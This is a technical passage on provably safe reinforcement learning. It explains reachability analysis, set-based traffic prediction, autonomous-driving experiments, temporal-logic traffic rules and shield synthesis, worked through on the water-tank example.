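The method computes the reachable states for all available actions at once and records which action leads to which states. For example, if a car travelling at 10 m/s applies a constant acceleration a for one second, and disturbances shift its position by up to 0.3 m, it travels 10 + a/2 m, give or take 0.3 m. If the unsafe set begins 11 m ahead, the condition 10 + a/2 + 0.3 < 11 gives a < 1.4 m/s². When the agent proposes 2 m/s², the optimiser can lower this to just below 1.4 m/s² without recomputing the reachable set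 for each candidate.

The method is conservative because the computed set is larger than the true one, its error term has to cover all actions together, and only plans of a chosen form are considered, such as two phases of constant input. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that finer time steps, smaller sets and more phases can make each of these effects as small as desired, but these changes all take more computation.

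The sets also grow with time. In the table, the range of positions widens from 0.2 to 3 m in two seconds, because the plan does not react to the wind. A feedback controller that steers back towards the planned path keeps the set narrower. Kochdumper and colleagues include one for road traffic, where their disturbances are large.

Computation also takes time, during which the car keeps moving. To account for this in the proof, the method reserves a fixed time for the computation, predicts all states the car could be in when that time ends, and starts the check from those states. If the computation overruns, the car continues with the previous safe plan.

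### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from U and finds every state from which the system could be forced into U within the horizon. These states form the backward reachable tube. The method treats control as a game in which the agent tries to avoid U while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance at every moment.

To compute the tube, the engineer first picks a function ℓ that is positive outside U and zero or negative inside it, usually the distance to U. The value V of a state is the smallest ℓ that occurs during the run if both sides play as well as they can. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the recursion for discrete time. In the notation used here, with K as the last step, it reads

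V(s, K) = ℓ(s)

V(s, k) = min( ℓ(s), max_a min_w V(g(s, a, w), k + 1) ).

The outer minimum gives the closest approach to U, now or later. Inside it, the agent picks the action with the best result, and the opponent responds with the worst disturbance for that action. The tube at step k consists of all states with V(s, k) ≤ 0.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and ℓ is its distance to the wall. Its brakes normally deliver 5 m/s², but the opponent can reduce this to 4 m/s², for example by making the road wet. The car then needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. From 11 m away, the value would be +1 m with normal braking, but against the opponent it is −1.5 m. With the same opponent and a horizon of only one second, the value would be +3 m, because the car covers 8 m in that second and has not yet reached the wall.

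The tube therefore grows as the horizon gets longer. Once it stops growing, the states outside it form the largest control invariant set. V in this example is then d − v²/(2 × 4), the barrier function from the braking example with the weaker brakes.

In continuous time the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, write as

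∂V/∂t + max_a min_w ∇V · f(s, a, w) = 0.

Here f is the velocity of the state and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. A computer solves the equation on a grid, moving backwards in time from V = ℓ. After each step it keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a state added to the tube is never removed. During operation, the agent can take any action while it is well outside the tube. At the edge, the safety filter uses the gradient of V to find the action that leads away from danger.

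The two methods answer different questions at different costs:

| | Forward sets | Hamilton–Jacobi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The machine's current state | The unsafe set |
| Result | Where one plan, or a family of plans, could lead | Every state from which the opponent can force a violation |
| Shapes | Boxes, polytopes, zonotopes or curved versions of them | Any shape the grid can resolve |
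| Disturbance | A bounded set; the plan or feedback rule stays fixed | An opponent to whom the agent can react |
| A new obstacle appears | One more intersection test | A new computation of the tube |
| Growth with n state variables | Proportional to n⁵ for the algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues | Exponential |

Going from four variables to eight multiplies n⁵ by 32. On a grid with 31 points per variable, the same change multiplies the number of points by more than 900,000. The figure for forward sets doesn't include correcting the action. In the projection method, that correction is a mixed-integer problem, which can itself take exponential time in the worst case.

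The grid solution also needs a margin, because it can misclassify states near the edge of the tube. It converges to the true tube only as the grid gets finer. The forward methods described above already account for their own errors in the computed set.

### Is four still the limit?

Grid solvers in 2026 are still limited to roughly the four state variables that Krasowski and colleagues took from a 2018 paper, but computations below that limit have become much faster.

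Weekly and Bayen report that earlier applications typically spent minutes to hours computing a tube before the mission and then looked up its values. Their solver, running on a single workstation graphics card, computed the tube in about 9 milliseconds for a standard three-variable pursuit problem and about 16 milliseconds for a four-variable one. On an embedded computer suitable for a robot, it solved the four-variable problem 19 times a second. A robot can therefore recompute its tube when the wind or friction changes, at least for small models.

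The four-variable result used only 31 points per variable. With 51, the computation took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the time available for each cycle of a 30 Hz control loop. Six variables at 31 points each would need almost 890 million grid points. Weekly and Bayen say they "only move the constants" and leave the exponential growth unchanged. Four variables is not a strict limit, since a coarse grid and hours of computation allow somewhat more, and Weekly and Bayen cite another program that makes larger problems tractable on ordinary processors.

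Neural networks can handle many more dimensions than grids. DeepReach (2021) replaces the grid with a network trained to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled points. Feng and colleagues instead train networks on the discrete recursion, working backwards through the horizon in short windows. Their largest benchmark has 80 dimensions, but it tests reaching a target, and their avoidance benchmark uses a quadrotor. They also trained a filter for a model race car that takes more than 16,000 input values per step, and it avoided collisions on a physical car.

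These results do not extend the hard guarantee to 80 dimensions, because a trained network only approximates V and somebody still has to verify the result before it can count as a proof. A small error where V is near zero can cause a lost state to be labeled safe. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value only in the limit where the equation's error vanishes over the whole domain. Its method trains the network to overestimate the unsafe tube, so that errors should be on the cautious side. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach needs a lot of data and has difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

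### Unsafe sets that move

An obstacle that moves on a timetable, such as a lifting bridge, is easy to include. The engineer adds a clock to the state and calls the pair (s, t) unsafe whenever s lies in U_t, the unsafe set at time t. The moving set becomes a fixed set in a larger space, and the equivalence with safe sets still holds. The Hamilton–Jacobi value already depends on time, so this doesn't require another grid axis.

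Another driver's movements are not known in advance, and a state that includes every driver soon becomes too large for a grid. The usual alternative is to predict everywhere each vehicle could be during every future time interval, and to treat those regions as the unsafe sets. Ten other drivers then add ten moving regions on the road instead of forty state variables.

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, compute each occupancy from three simplified models:

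- The vehicle's acceleration stays within a physical limit.
- The vehicle follows its permitted lanes, does not reverse and keeps to a speed limit with some tolerance.
- Certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the agent's car.

Each of the three models gives a region that contains all behaviour consistent with it, and the prediction is the overlap of these regions. If a vehicle breaks one of the rules, the software relaxes or drops the corresponding assumption. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles and time intervals.

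The regions grow quickly. A vehicle that can accelerate or brake at 11.5 m/s² could be 0.9 m ahead of or behind its expected position after 0.4 seconds, almost 6 m after one second and 23 m after two. The prediction needs the lane and speed rules to limit this growth. The occupancies also ignore how people react to one another. A human who merges in dense traffic expects the driver behind to make room, but the prediction includes the case where that driver does not.

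### Legal and passive safety

Because another driver can always ram a stationary car, engineers weaken the specification so that the agent only has to avoid causing a collision. There are two common ways to do this.

Under legal safety, the proof assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules. The unsafe set still contains every collision, but a run in which another road user breaks the rules lies outside the model. A collision in such a run does not refute the proof, and the proof gives no protection against it. Wang and Althoff recommend handing over to an emergency planner in such cases to reduce the damage.

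Passive safety, which is common in robotics, shrinks the unsafe set to collisions that happen while the robot itself is moving. A stationary robot then satisfies the specification whatever anyone else does, so standing still is a safe end state for every plan. This suits a slow robot in a warehouse but is poorly suited to a car, because a car stopped in the middle of a motorway satisfies the specification too.

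Both versions affect how experiments count collisions. Many driving studies replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles cannot react to the agent. A recorded car may rear-end the simulated one, and the studies below do not attribute such collisions to the agent.

### Lane changes on recorded motorways

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff ran an early test of predicted occupancies with a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). The agent could change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. A verified cruise control served as the fail-safe controller. The tasks came from about five hours of drone footage of traffic on German motorways. For each task, the researchers removed one recorded car and had the agent drive from that car's first position to its last.

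For every option, a planner generated trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and attached full braking at the end. The car never carried out this braking, which was there only to show that the car could still stop safely from the end of the trajectory. If the trajectory overlapped with a predicted occupancy, the safety layer removed the option. When no option was left, the cruise control took over.

The study trained networks with and without memory of earlier inputs and tested them on scenarios not used in training.

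| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Without memory, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The safety layer prevented all collisions for which the agent was responsible, but both agents reached the goal less often. Their average speeds stayed close to those of the human drivers. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the agents' caution mainly to dense traffic, where the predicted occupancies leave little free road.

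A second comparison tested agents that had the layer only in training or only in testing. Agents trained with the layer and tested without it collided in 23 and 27 per cent of the scenarios, far more often than agents that had never had one. They had not experienced dangerous situations in training, so they had not learned to avoid them. Agents trained without the layer and tested with it caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of the scenarios, as often as the better agent trained with it. For an agent that learns in simulation, adding the layer only after training worked as well as training with it.

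The layer cut the number of training steps needed from three million to one million. But each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, because the layer had to check every option, so training took 16 times as long.

### Correcting actions instead of removing them

Kochdumper and colleagues gave the agent continuous control of steering and acceleration and changed each unsafe action as little as possible to make it safe. They tested the method on 2,000 traffic scenarios with an agent trained without the safety check. On its own, the agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached the goal in 95.35 per cent of them. With the check, it never collided and reached the goal in 96.25 per cent. Computing a correction took 0.043 seconds on average.

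This looks better than the lane-changing result, where staying safe kept the agents from reaching many of their goals, but the traffic experiment had a weaker safety requirement. It looked only 0.8 seconds ahead and did not require the car to end in a safe state. The proof therefore covers only 0.8 seconds at a time, and the absence of collisions over whole scenarios was observed in tests rather than proved. The weaker requirement may explain part of the higher success rate.

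In another experiment, the small race car hit an obstacle when the agent drove alone. With the check running on its own processor, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. The researchers had made the car's model conformant by recording the real car's behaviour and setting the disturbance bounds wide enough to include everything they recorded.

A simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that led partly through a forbidden region. The agent trained with the check never entered the region and finished learning after 400,000 steps. An agent that received a penalty for each violation needed two million steps and still entered the region afterwards. The safe region was convex in this task, so the optimisation involved no yes-or-no choices and each correction took only 0.004 seconds.

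In a third task, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew through 100 tunnels filled with boxes. The researchers compared their corrections with those of an earlier method that plans with a simplified model. Both methods intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88 per cent), but the average correction fell from 1.22 m/s with the earlier method to 1.13 m/s with the new one. The gain is modest, and with so many corrections the agent was not really controlling the quadrotor.

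### Online reachability against barrier functions

Wang and Althoff used an agent with continuous control. The agent proposes a two-second trajectory, and the safety layer changes it to the closest one that avoids all predicted occupancies and ends in an invariably safe state. From such a state, the car can avoid collisions indefinitely as long as others obey the rules. The car replans every 0.4 seconds. If no new trajectory exists, it follows the old one to its end and then switches to an emergency planner.

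The researchers turned 16.5 hours of recorded motorway traffic into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each. Before training, they removed the 16.5 per cent of scenarios in which the layer could find no safe trajectory from the human-driven car's starting state. The agent trained with the layer caused no collisions, never left the road and learned faster than an agent without it. In a separate run, the researchers used random actions, which test the layer more severely than a trained agent does, and 11.5 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle.

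They compared online reachability with a barrier-function method that Wang published in 2022 for motorways. Both methods received random actions and planned over horizons between 0.04 and 4 seconds. The share of unsafe runs rose with the horizon for the barrier method, but was zero at every horizon for online reachability.

The result is better evidence about prediction than about barrier functions. The barrier method assumed that every car ahead stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. This was cautious enough over 0.4 seconds, but over one second it failed to account for a car that changed lanes, while the predicted occupancy contained that car's actual position. The barrier method was also designed for one time step, so the researchers had to extend it by estimating later states. They did not test a barrier function that used the same predicted occupancies, so the comparison cannot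 show whether the barrier condition itself gets worse with longer horizons.

The safety layer was still too slow. One pass took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, and predicting the other vehicles took the largest share of that time. Wang and Althoff expected a version written entirely in C++ to run faster than their prototype, which was partly in Python.

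## Which safety rules depend on the past?

Keeping an agent out of unsafe sets has far greater drawbacks in town than on a motorway. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated car on about 5,000 traffic scenarios recorded at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. As in the motorway study of lane changes, the agent replaced one recorded car in each scenario. They left out pedestrians and cyclists and gave the agent the exact positions of the other vehicles.

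The agent chose among 63 manoeuvres, each combining a lane, a direction at the next junction and an acceleration. A planner turned the manoeuvre into a trajectory and attached an emergency ending. The car would either brake fully to a standstill, or accelerate fully until it had left the junction and then brake. The safety layer removed every manoeuvre for which no such trajectory passed both of its checks:

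- The lane check required a safe distance from vehicles ahead and, during a lane change, from all vehicles in the target lane.
- The junction check looked for conflict zones, the places where another vehicle's possible lanes cross the agent's path. It treated each zone as blocked from the earliest moment the other vehicle could arrive, with no end time.

A car's earliest possible arrival can be much sooner than its likely one. A car 50 m from the zone at 10 m/s arrives after 5 seconds if it holds its speed. In the study, every vehicle could accelerate at up to 8 m/s². Even if predicted speeds are also capped at 50 km/h, the zone counts as blocked after about 3.7 seconds, and it stays blocked until the car can no longer reach it.

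The researchers also trained agents with only one of the two checks. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal, then the share in which it caused a collision.

| Agent | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane check only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction check only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
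| Both checks | 29.9% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.0% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

Only the two checks together prevented all collisions caused by the agent, but with both, the agent reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenarios. It reached its goal more often at two of the three junctions with the lane check alone, and less often at all three with the junction check alone.

### Were the sets to blame?

Krasowski takes the car's long waits at junctions as a sign that safe and unsafe sets alone are not enough. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the check left out right of way, which a set-based check can include.

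Right of way limits what other drivers may do, so an engineer can include it in the model of those drivers. Koschi and Althoff (2020) do this in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, with an optional constraint that keeps other vehicles out of any area where crossing traffic currently has priority. With this constraint, if the agent is on the priority road, the model predicts that a car in a side street will wait, so the conflict zone stays free. The specification is still "never enter the unsafe set", but the unsafe set is smaller.

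The junction study took its predictions from CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool that also assumes other drivers obey traffic rules. But the study didn't test the junction check with a priority constraint, so its figures don't measure how much of the loss such a constraint would recover. The constraint would help only where the agent has priority, because an agent that has to yield would still be waiting for a gap.

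Krasowski and colleagues blamed the low success rate mainly on cautious parameter settings, which they needed for the guarantee under their assumptions. They expected accounting for traffic rules to help, and cited early tests at a fourth junction, where the agent mostly stopped because the safety check ignored signs and lights. They also suggested better predictions and a more capable fail-safe planner. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, improve predictions by considering how vehicles influence one another, which shrinks the predicted sets.

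Right of way at a German junction also depends very little on the past. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) assigns a number to each combination of traffic sign and direction. Driving straight ahead on a priority road gets a 5, a give-way sign a 2 and a stop sign a 1, and the vehicle with the higher number goes first. The vehicles' current positions and directions are enough to work this out. The past matters only because a driver who yields must wait half a second after the other car has left the conflict area.

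### A rule that no set can express

By contrast, a stop sign rule can depend on the past. Suppose a car may enter a junction only after standing still at the stop line for three steps in a row. The physical state is the car's position and speed. Of the three runs in the table, A and B follow the rule and C breaks it.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | standing at the line | approaching | approaching |
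| 1 | standing at the line | standing at the line | standing at the line |
| 2 | standing at the line | standing at the line | standing at the line |
| 3 | in the junction | standing at the line | in the junction |
| 4 | beyond the junction | in the junction | beyond the junction |

At step 3, runs A and C are in the same state, with the same position and speed. But run A has obeyed the rule, while run C has broken it because it stood still for only two steps.

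No safe set can allow the lawful runs A and B but exclude the unlawful run C. A set that allows run A must contain the states of standing at the line, being in the junction and being beyond it. To allow run B, it must also contain the approach. Run C visits only these states, so the set allows it too.

A set that changes with time doesn't help either. At every step, run C is in the same state as run A or run B, so it stays inside any such set that contains both A and B. The engineer could prevent every violation by banning the car from the junction, but then the car would never get across.

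Some safety rules depend on the past. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, call these rules non-Markovian because the current state is not enough to decide which actions are safe. They note that most provably safe methods use only the current state.

### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic formulas are statements about runs, made from predicates and a few operators. In the table, p and q stand for predicates, such as "the car is standing at the line", or for longer formulas.

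| Formula | In words | Holds at step t if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds at t and at every later step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at t or at some later step |
| X p | next p | p holds at step t + 1 |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at t or at some later step, and p holds at every step from t until then |

At step 0 of run A, X(standing) holds because the car is still standing at step 1. F(in junction) holds and G(standing) fails because the car enters the junction at step 3. "Standing U in junction" also holds, since the car stands at every step until it enters. In run B, that formula fails at step 0 because the car is neither standing nor in the junction.

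Engineers combine the operators with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For example, G(p → X q) requires q to be true one step after every step where p is true. Some logics also have operators that refer to the past, such as O, where O p is true if p was true at least once up to now.

### Steps, seconds and measured values

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues consider temporal logic a natural choice for traffic rules because such rules often prescribe a sequence of actions. To turn a law into a formula, someone first has to collect the statutes and court decisions, restate the rule precisely in ordinary language and define the predicates.

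Linear temporal logic, or LTL, has the four operators in the table and no clock. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it for traffic rules, which they describe as fuzzy and not well defined. A simpler rule comes from Alechina and Logan, who take it from a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and others. An agent controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank. Rapid switching damages the valve, so after closing it has to stay closed for at least three seconds. With steps of one second, this becomes

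G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The same formula with "open" and "closed" swapped covers opening.

The formula represents seconds by repeating the X operator, which works only if the time step is fixed. Maierhofer and colleagues reject LTL for their junction rules because it can't model a duration. With the 0.04-second steps of the Aachen scenarios, a three-second wait would need about 75 nested X operators, and the formula would have to change if the time step did.

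Metric temporal logic, or MTL, adds a time interval to each operator. F[0,3] p, for instance, means that p holds at some point within the next three seconds. Slightly simplified, the stop rule of Maierhofer and colleagues reads

G(crossing a stop line at a stop sign → O(G[0,3] standing before the line)).

Before the car crosses the line, it must have stood in front of it for three seconds. The rule does not apply where traffic lights are working. German law requires drivers to stop and give way at this sign, but the researchers set the three-second duration. They also defined standing as a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero, and being in front of the line as being less than 1 m from it.

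The O operator covers all of the run so far, so a stop at an earlier junction would also satisfy the formula. This is not a problem in the paper's scenarios, because each contains only one junction.

The researchers tested the formula on recorded traffic at two of the Aachen junctions, and about 90 per cent of the vehicles complied. That figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most of the vehicles never crossed a line with a stop sign and so satisfied the "if … then" automatically. Drivers who broke the rule typically rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

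Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies the timed operators to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its predicates compare measured quantities. Suppose a car that gets closer than one second behind the vehicle in front, perhaps because that vehicle has just cut in, has three seconds to restore the gap. With d(t) as the gap in metres and v(t) as the car's speed in metres per second, the rule is

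G(d(t) < v(t) → F[0,3] d(t) ≥ v(t)).

At 20 m/s, the car must return to a distance of at least 20 m within three seconds, or to a smaller distance if it slows down. Because the signals are numbers, a computer can also calculate by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula, which is useful in continuous spaces.

### When a violation is final

Once run C enters the junction at step 3, nothing the car does later can make the run lawful. The first four states of the run are a bad prefix, a finite beginning that violates the formula however the run continues. A formula expresses a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.

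If every violation of a rule happens at a definite step, a check that approves actions one at a time can prevent violations by rejecting any action that would complete a bad prefix. As with safe and unsafe sets, the check may have to intervene some steps earlier.

The gap rule is a safety property even though it contains "eventually", because if three seconds pass and the gap is still too small, the violation is final. Without the time limit, the car could always restore the gap later, so no finite run would prove a violation. The rule would then be a liveness property, which needs a different kind of proof.

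"Until" has a similar trap. Take a road with one junction, where "standing" again means standing at the line. An engineer might write the stop rule as

¬(in junction) U (standing ∧ X standing ∧ XX standing).

The formula requires the car to stay out of the junction until it begins a three-step stop, and also requires that the stop takes place. A car that parks at home and never drives to the junction therefore violates the formula, although it has done nothing wrong and no finite part of its run is a bad prefix.

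The usual solution is the weak until, which is also satisfied if the car stays out of the junction forever:

(p U q) ∨ G p.

Alechina and Logan avoid the problem by allowing only formulas built from "next" and "always", with "not" applied only to single predicates. Every violation of such a formula has a bad prefix. The valve rule can be written in this form.

### A monitor for the stop rule

To check the stop rule, a monitor automaton stores the number of steps the car has stood at the line, m, instead of the whole run. It updates m after each step and can stop counting at three.

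| Where the car is now | New value of m |
|---|---|
| Standing at the line | one more than before, but at most 3 |
| Moving in front of the line | 3 if it was already 3, otherwise 0 |
| In the junction | unchanged |
| Beyond the junction | 0 |

In run A, the monitor goes from m = 0 to 1, 2 and 3, so the car enters the junction with m = 3. In run C, the monitor shows 0, 1 and 2, so the car enters with m = 2. The two cars are in the same state at step 3, but their pairs of state and memory differ.

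These pairs form a larger state space. If δ is the monitor's update rule and g the law of motion, one step of the enlarged system is

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, w_t)

m_{t+1} = δ(m_t, s_{t+1}).

The stop rule now has a safe set:

S′ = all pairs (s, m) in which the car is outside the junction or m = 3.

A run obeys the rule exactly when all its pairs are in S′. The unsafe set is the complement of S′, which contains the pairs where the car is in the junction and m is below 3.

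All the methods for safe sets apply to S′, including the search for a control invariant subset. While m is below 3, the stop line acts like the wall in the braking example. Once m reaches 3, the car may cross the line if no other rule forbids it.

The memory can also change which physical states are safe. The water tank holds 100 litres, and the agent must keep the level above 0 and below 100. While the valve is open, the level rises by 1 to 2 litres per second. Without the valve rule, the agent could open the valve for one second at 97 litres, since the level would reach at most 99. With the rule, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so the agent can open it only at 93 litres or less. An engineer who checked the level and the valve timing separately would miss this, because opening the valve at 97 litres breaks neither rule during the first second but leaves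 no way to obey both afterwards.

The learning agent should also receive m as an input, so that its state satisfies the Markov assumption behind its learning algorithm. When stopped at the line, the agent may enter the junction if m = 3 and must wait otherwise. If it saw only position and speed, the same observation would come with different permitted actions, and the assumption would fail.

### The price of memory

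Suppose the physical model has 100 positions and 100 speeds, giving 10,000 states. The monitor has four values, so the enlarged model has up to 40,000 states. The real number is lower because many combinations of physical state and monitor value never occur. For example, a car far from any junction always has m = 0.

The factor can be much larger than four, depending on how the engineer writes the rule. If the rule requires a three-second stop and each step lasts 0.04 seconds, the monitor has to count to 75, so it has 76 values and the model has up to 760,000 states. With several rules, the numbers of monitor values multiply. Three unrelated rules with four values each have 64 combinations, which turn the 10,000 states into as many as 640,000.

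An algorithm can build the monitor for any safety formula in LTL, but Alechina and Logan report that the monitor's size can be double exponential in the length of the formula. If the bound were 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, it would be 16 for n = 2 and 65,536 for n = 4. Useful formulas can stay far below this bound. The monitor for the stop rule, for example, grows only in proportion to the waiting time. But a long rulebook can produce a monitor too large to build, even when none of its rules looks like a problem on its own.

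An engineer could have added the stop-sign counter by hand, without a formula. For safety rules in discrete time, a safe set on a suitably enlarged state space can provide any guarantee that temporal logic can. Temporal logic gives the engineer a compact notation, in which the valve rule fits on one line, and a systematic way to work out what information about the past the state must include. Storing this information adds states, whether the engineer chooses it by hand or derives it from a formula, and every method that computes a safe set has to search them. In a finite model, a computer can do this search and use the result to build a shield.

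## How are temporal rules enforced in finite systems?

For a finite system, a shield can be a simple table. For every state and every value of the monitor's memory, the table lists the actions the agent may take. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed in 2018 how to compute such a table from a temporal-logic formula. They adapted a method that Bloem and others had published in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. The computation, known as shield synthesis, has five steps:

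1. Translate the formula into a monitor automaton with an error state, which the automaton enters as soon as a run violates the formula.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a finite model that includes every observation that could follow each action.
3. Combine the two into a product, whose states are pairs (s, m) of a model state and a memory value.
4. Treat the product as a game. In each round the agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state.
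5. Compute the winning region W, which contains every pair from which the agent can avoid losing forever. Then list, for each pair in W, the actions that are certain to lead to another pair in W.

In symbols, the list for a pair (s, m) is

A(s, m) = all actions a for which (s′, m′) lies in W for every possible outcome s′,

where m′ is the memory value after the step. The opponent stands for the disturbance, so a strategy that beats it works in the worst case. W is the largest control invariant subset of the product's safe states, and the fixed-point procedure from the braking example finds it.

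### The water tank by hand

The main example of Alshiekh and colleagues is the hot-water tank with the valve rule. Its full specification combines a limit on the water level with two rules about timing:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The top line describes an ordinary safe set, and the other two apply the valve rule to closing and to opening.

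Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and always flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The level can therefore rise by up to 2 litres in one second if the valve is open, and fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. Whole litres are accurate enough for a calculation by hand.

The monitor needs six memory values to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Combining these with the levels 0 to 99 gives 600 pairs. Adding one error state and one state for behaviour outside the model gives 602 states, the number Alshiekh and colleagues report for their game.

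The fixed-point procedure removes the pairs that are already lost:

- Round 1 removes 98 and 99 litres if the valve has been open for only one or two seconds. It has to stay open, and the next second could bring the level to 100 litres or more. The round also removes 1 litre if the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, because the tank could run dry.
- Round 2 removes 96 and 97 litres if the valve has been open for one second, and 2 litres if it has been closed for one second. From these pairs, the next second could lead to a pair that round 1 removed.
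- Round 3 removes nothing, so the procedure stops.

Only nine pairs are lost even though they do not yet violate a limit. The remaining 585 pairs form the winning region, and the table gives the complete shield.

| Valve has been | Levels in W (litres) | Agent may keep the setting at | Agent may switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 1 second | 3–99 | 3–99 | never |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2–99 | 2–99 | never |
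| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | 2–99 | 1–93 |
| Open for 1 second | 1–95 | 1–95 | never |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1–97 | 1–97 | never |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | 1–97 | 4–99 |

The limit for opening the valve is again 93 litres. The agent may close the valve at 4 litres or more because up to 3 litres can flow out in three seconds, which leaves at least 1. Without the timing rules, it could close the valve at 2 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two limits, 93 and 4.

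Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the agent can choose freely whether to change it for most water levels. Through these choices it learns by trial and error when opening the valve saves energy, since it isn't told how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run of the shielded agent violates the formula if the run starts in W and the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the agent never gets stuck, because every pair in W has at least one action on its list. Both results follow from the induction for verified actions, so they hold during and after learning.

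Some specifications have no shield. If the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds instead of three, opening it could add 100 litres, which would be unsafe whatever the tank's level. Keeping it closed could let the tank run dry, so the winning region would be empty. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove a second property, minimal interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. At 94 litres, for example, the shield blocks opening the valve. The real inflow may be only 1 litre per second, but a tank with an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow would also fit the model, and it would reach 100 litres, so a shield that allowed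 the action would lose its guarantee.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this list of actions the maximally permissive winning strategy of the safety game. Any other strategy that is certain to win uses only actions from this list.

Minimal interference is relative to the abstraction, so a crude model can still make the shield block many actions that are safe in reality. The term also covers only which actions the shield blocks. When the shield replaces an action, the construction allows any fixed choice from the list, including one that greatly reduces the agent's reward.

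A learning algorithm can still find the best safe policy when a shield is used. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges here. For this to hold, the agent must observe the shield's memory, and if the shield picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must not change over time.

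### Why the model can be small

The abstraction only has to describe what matters for the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build a shield does not depend on the parts of the system that are irrelevant to safety. An agent controlling the tank might also observe the water temperature, the price of electricity and the time of day. These would make the agent's state space much larger, but the shield would still need only the water level and the valve's recent history.

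The longer 2017 version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* includes a more extreme case, the Atari game Seaquest. The agent steers a submarine and receives only the colour images on the screen. It must surface before its oxygen runs out, but if it still has plenty of oxygen, it must not surface before picking up a diver. To enforce these rules, the shield needs the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The researchers read these values directly from the game's simulator, so the shield did not have to interpret images.

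An engineer can shrink the model further by merging states, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the abstraction of the tank recorded only which ten-litre band the level was in, the product would have 60 pairs instead of 600. A level of 69 litres can move into the next band within a second, and without the exact level, the model would have to include a possible move into a higher band in each of the following seconds too. After three seconds, the level in the model could be in any band up to 90–99 litres. The agent could therefore open the valve only at 69 litres or less, instead of 93, and close it only at 40 litres or more, instead of 4. The guarantee would be as strong as before, but the agent would have much less freedom to save energy.

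### When the model leaves something out

A model can merge states and still be conformant, but it cannot leave out a possible behaviour. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, but the model allows at most 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres. One second later the level is 96, although the model predicted at most 95, and after three seconds the tank has overflowed.

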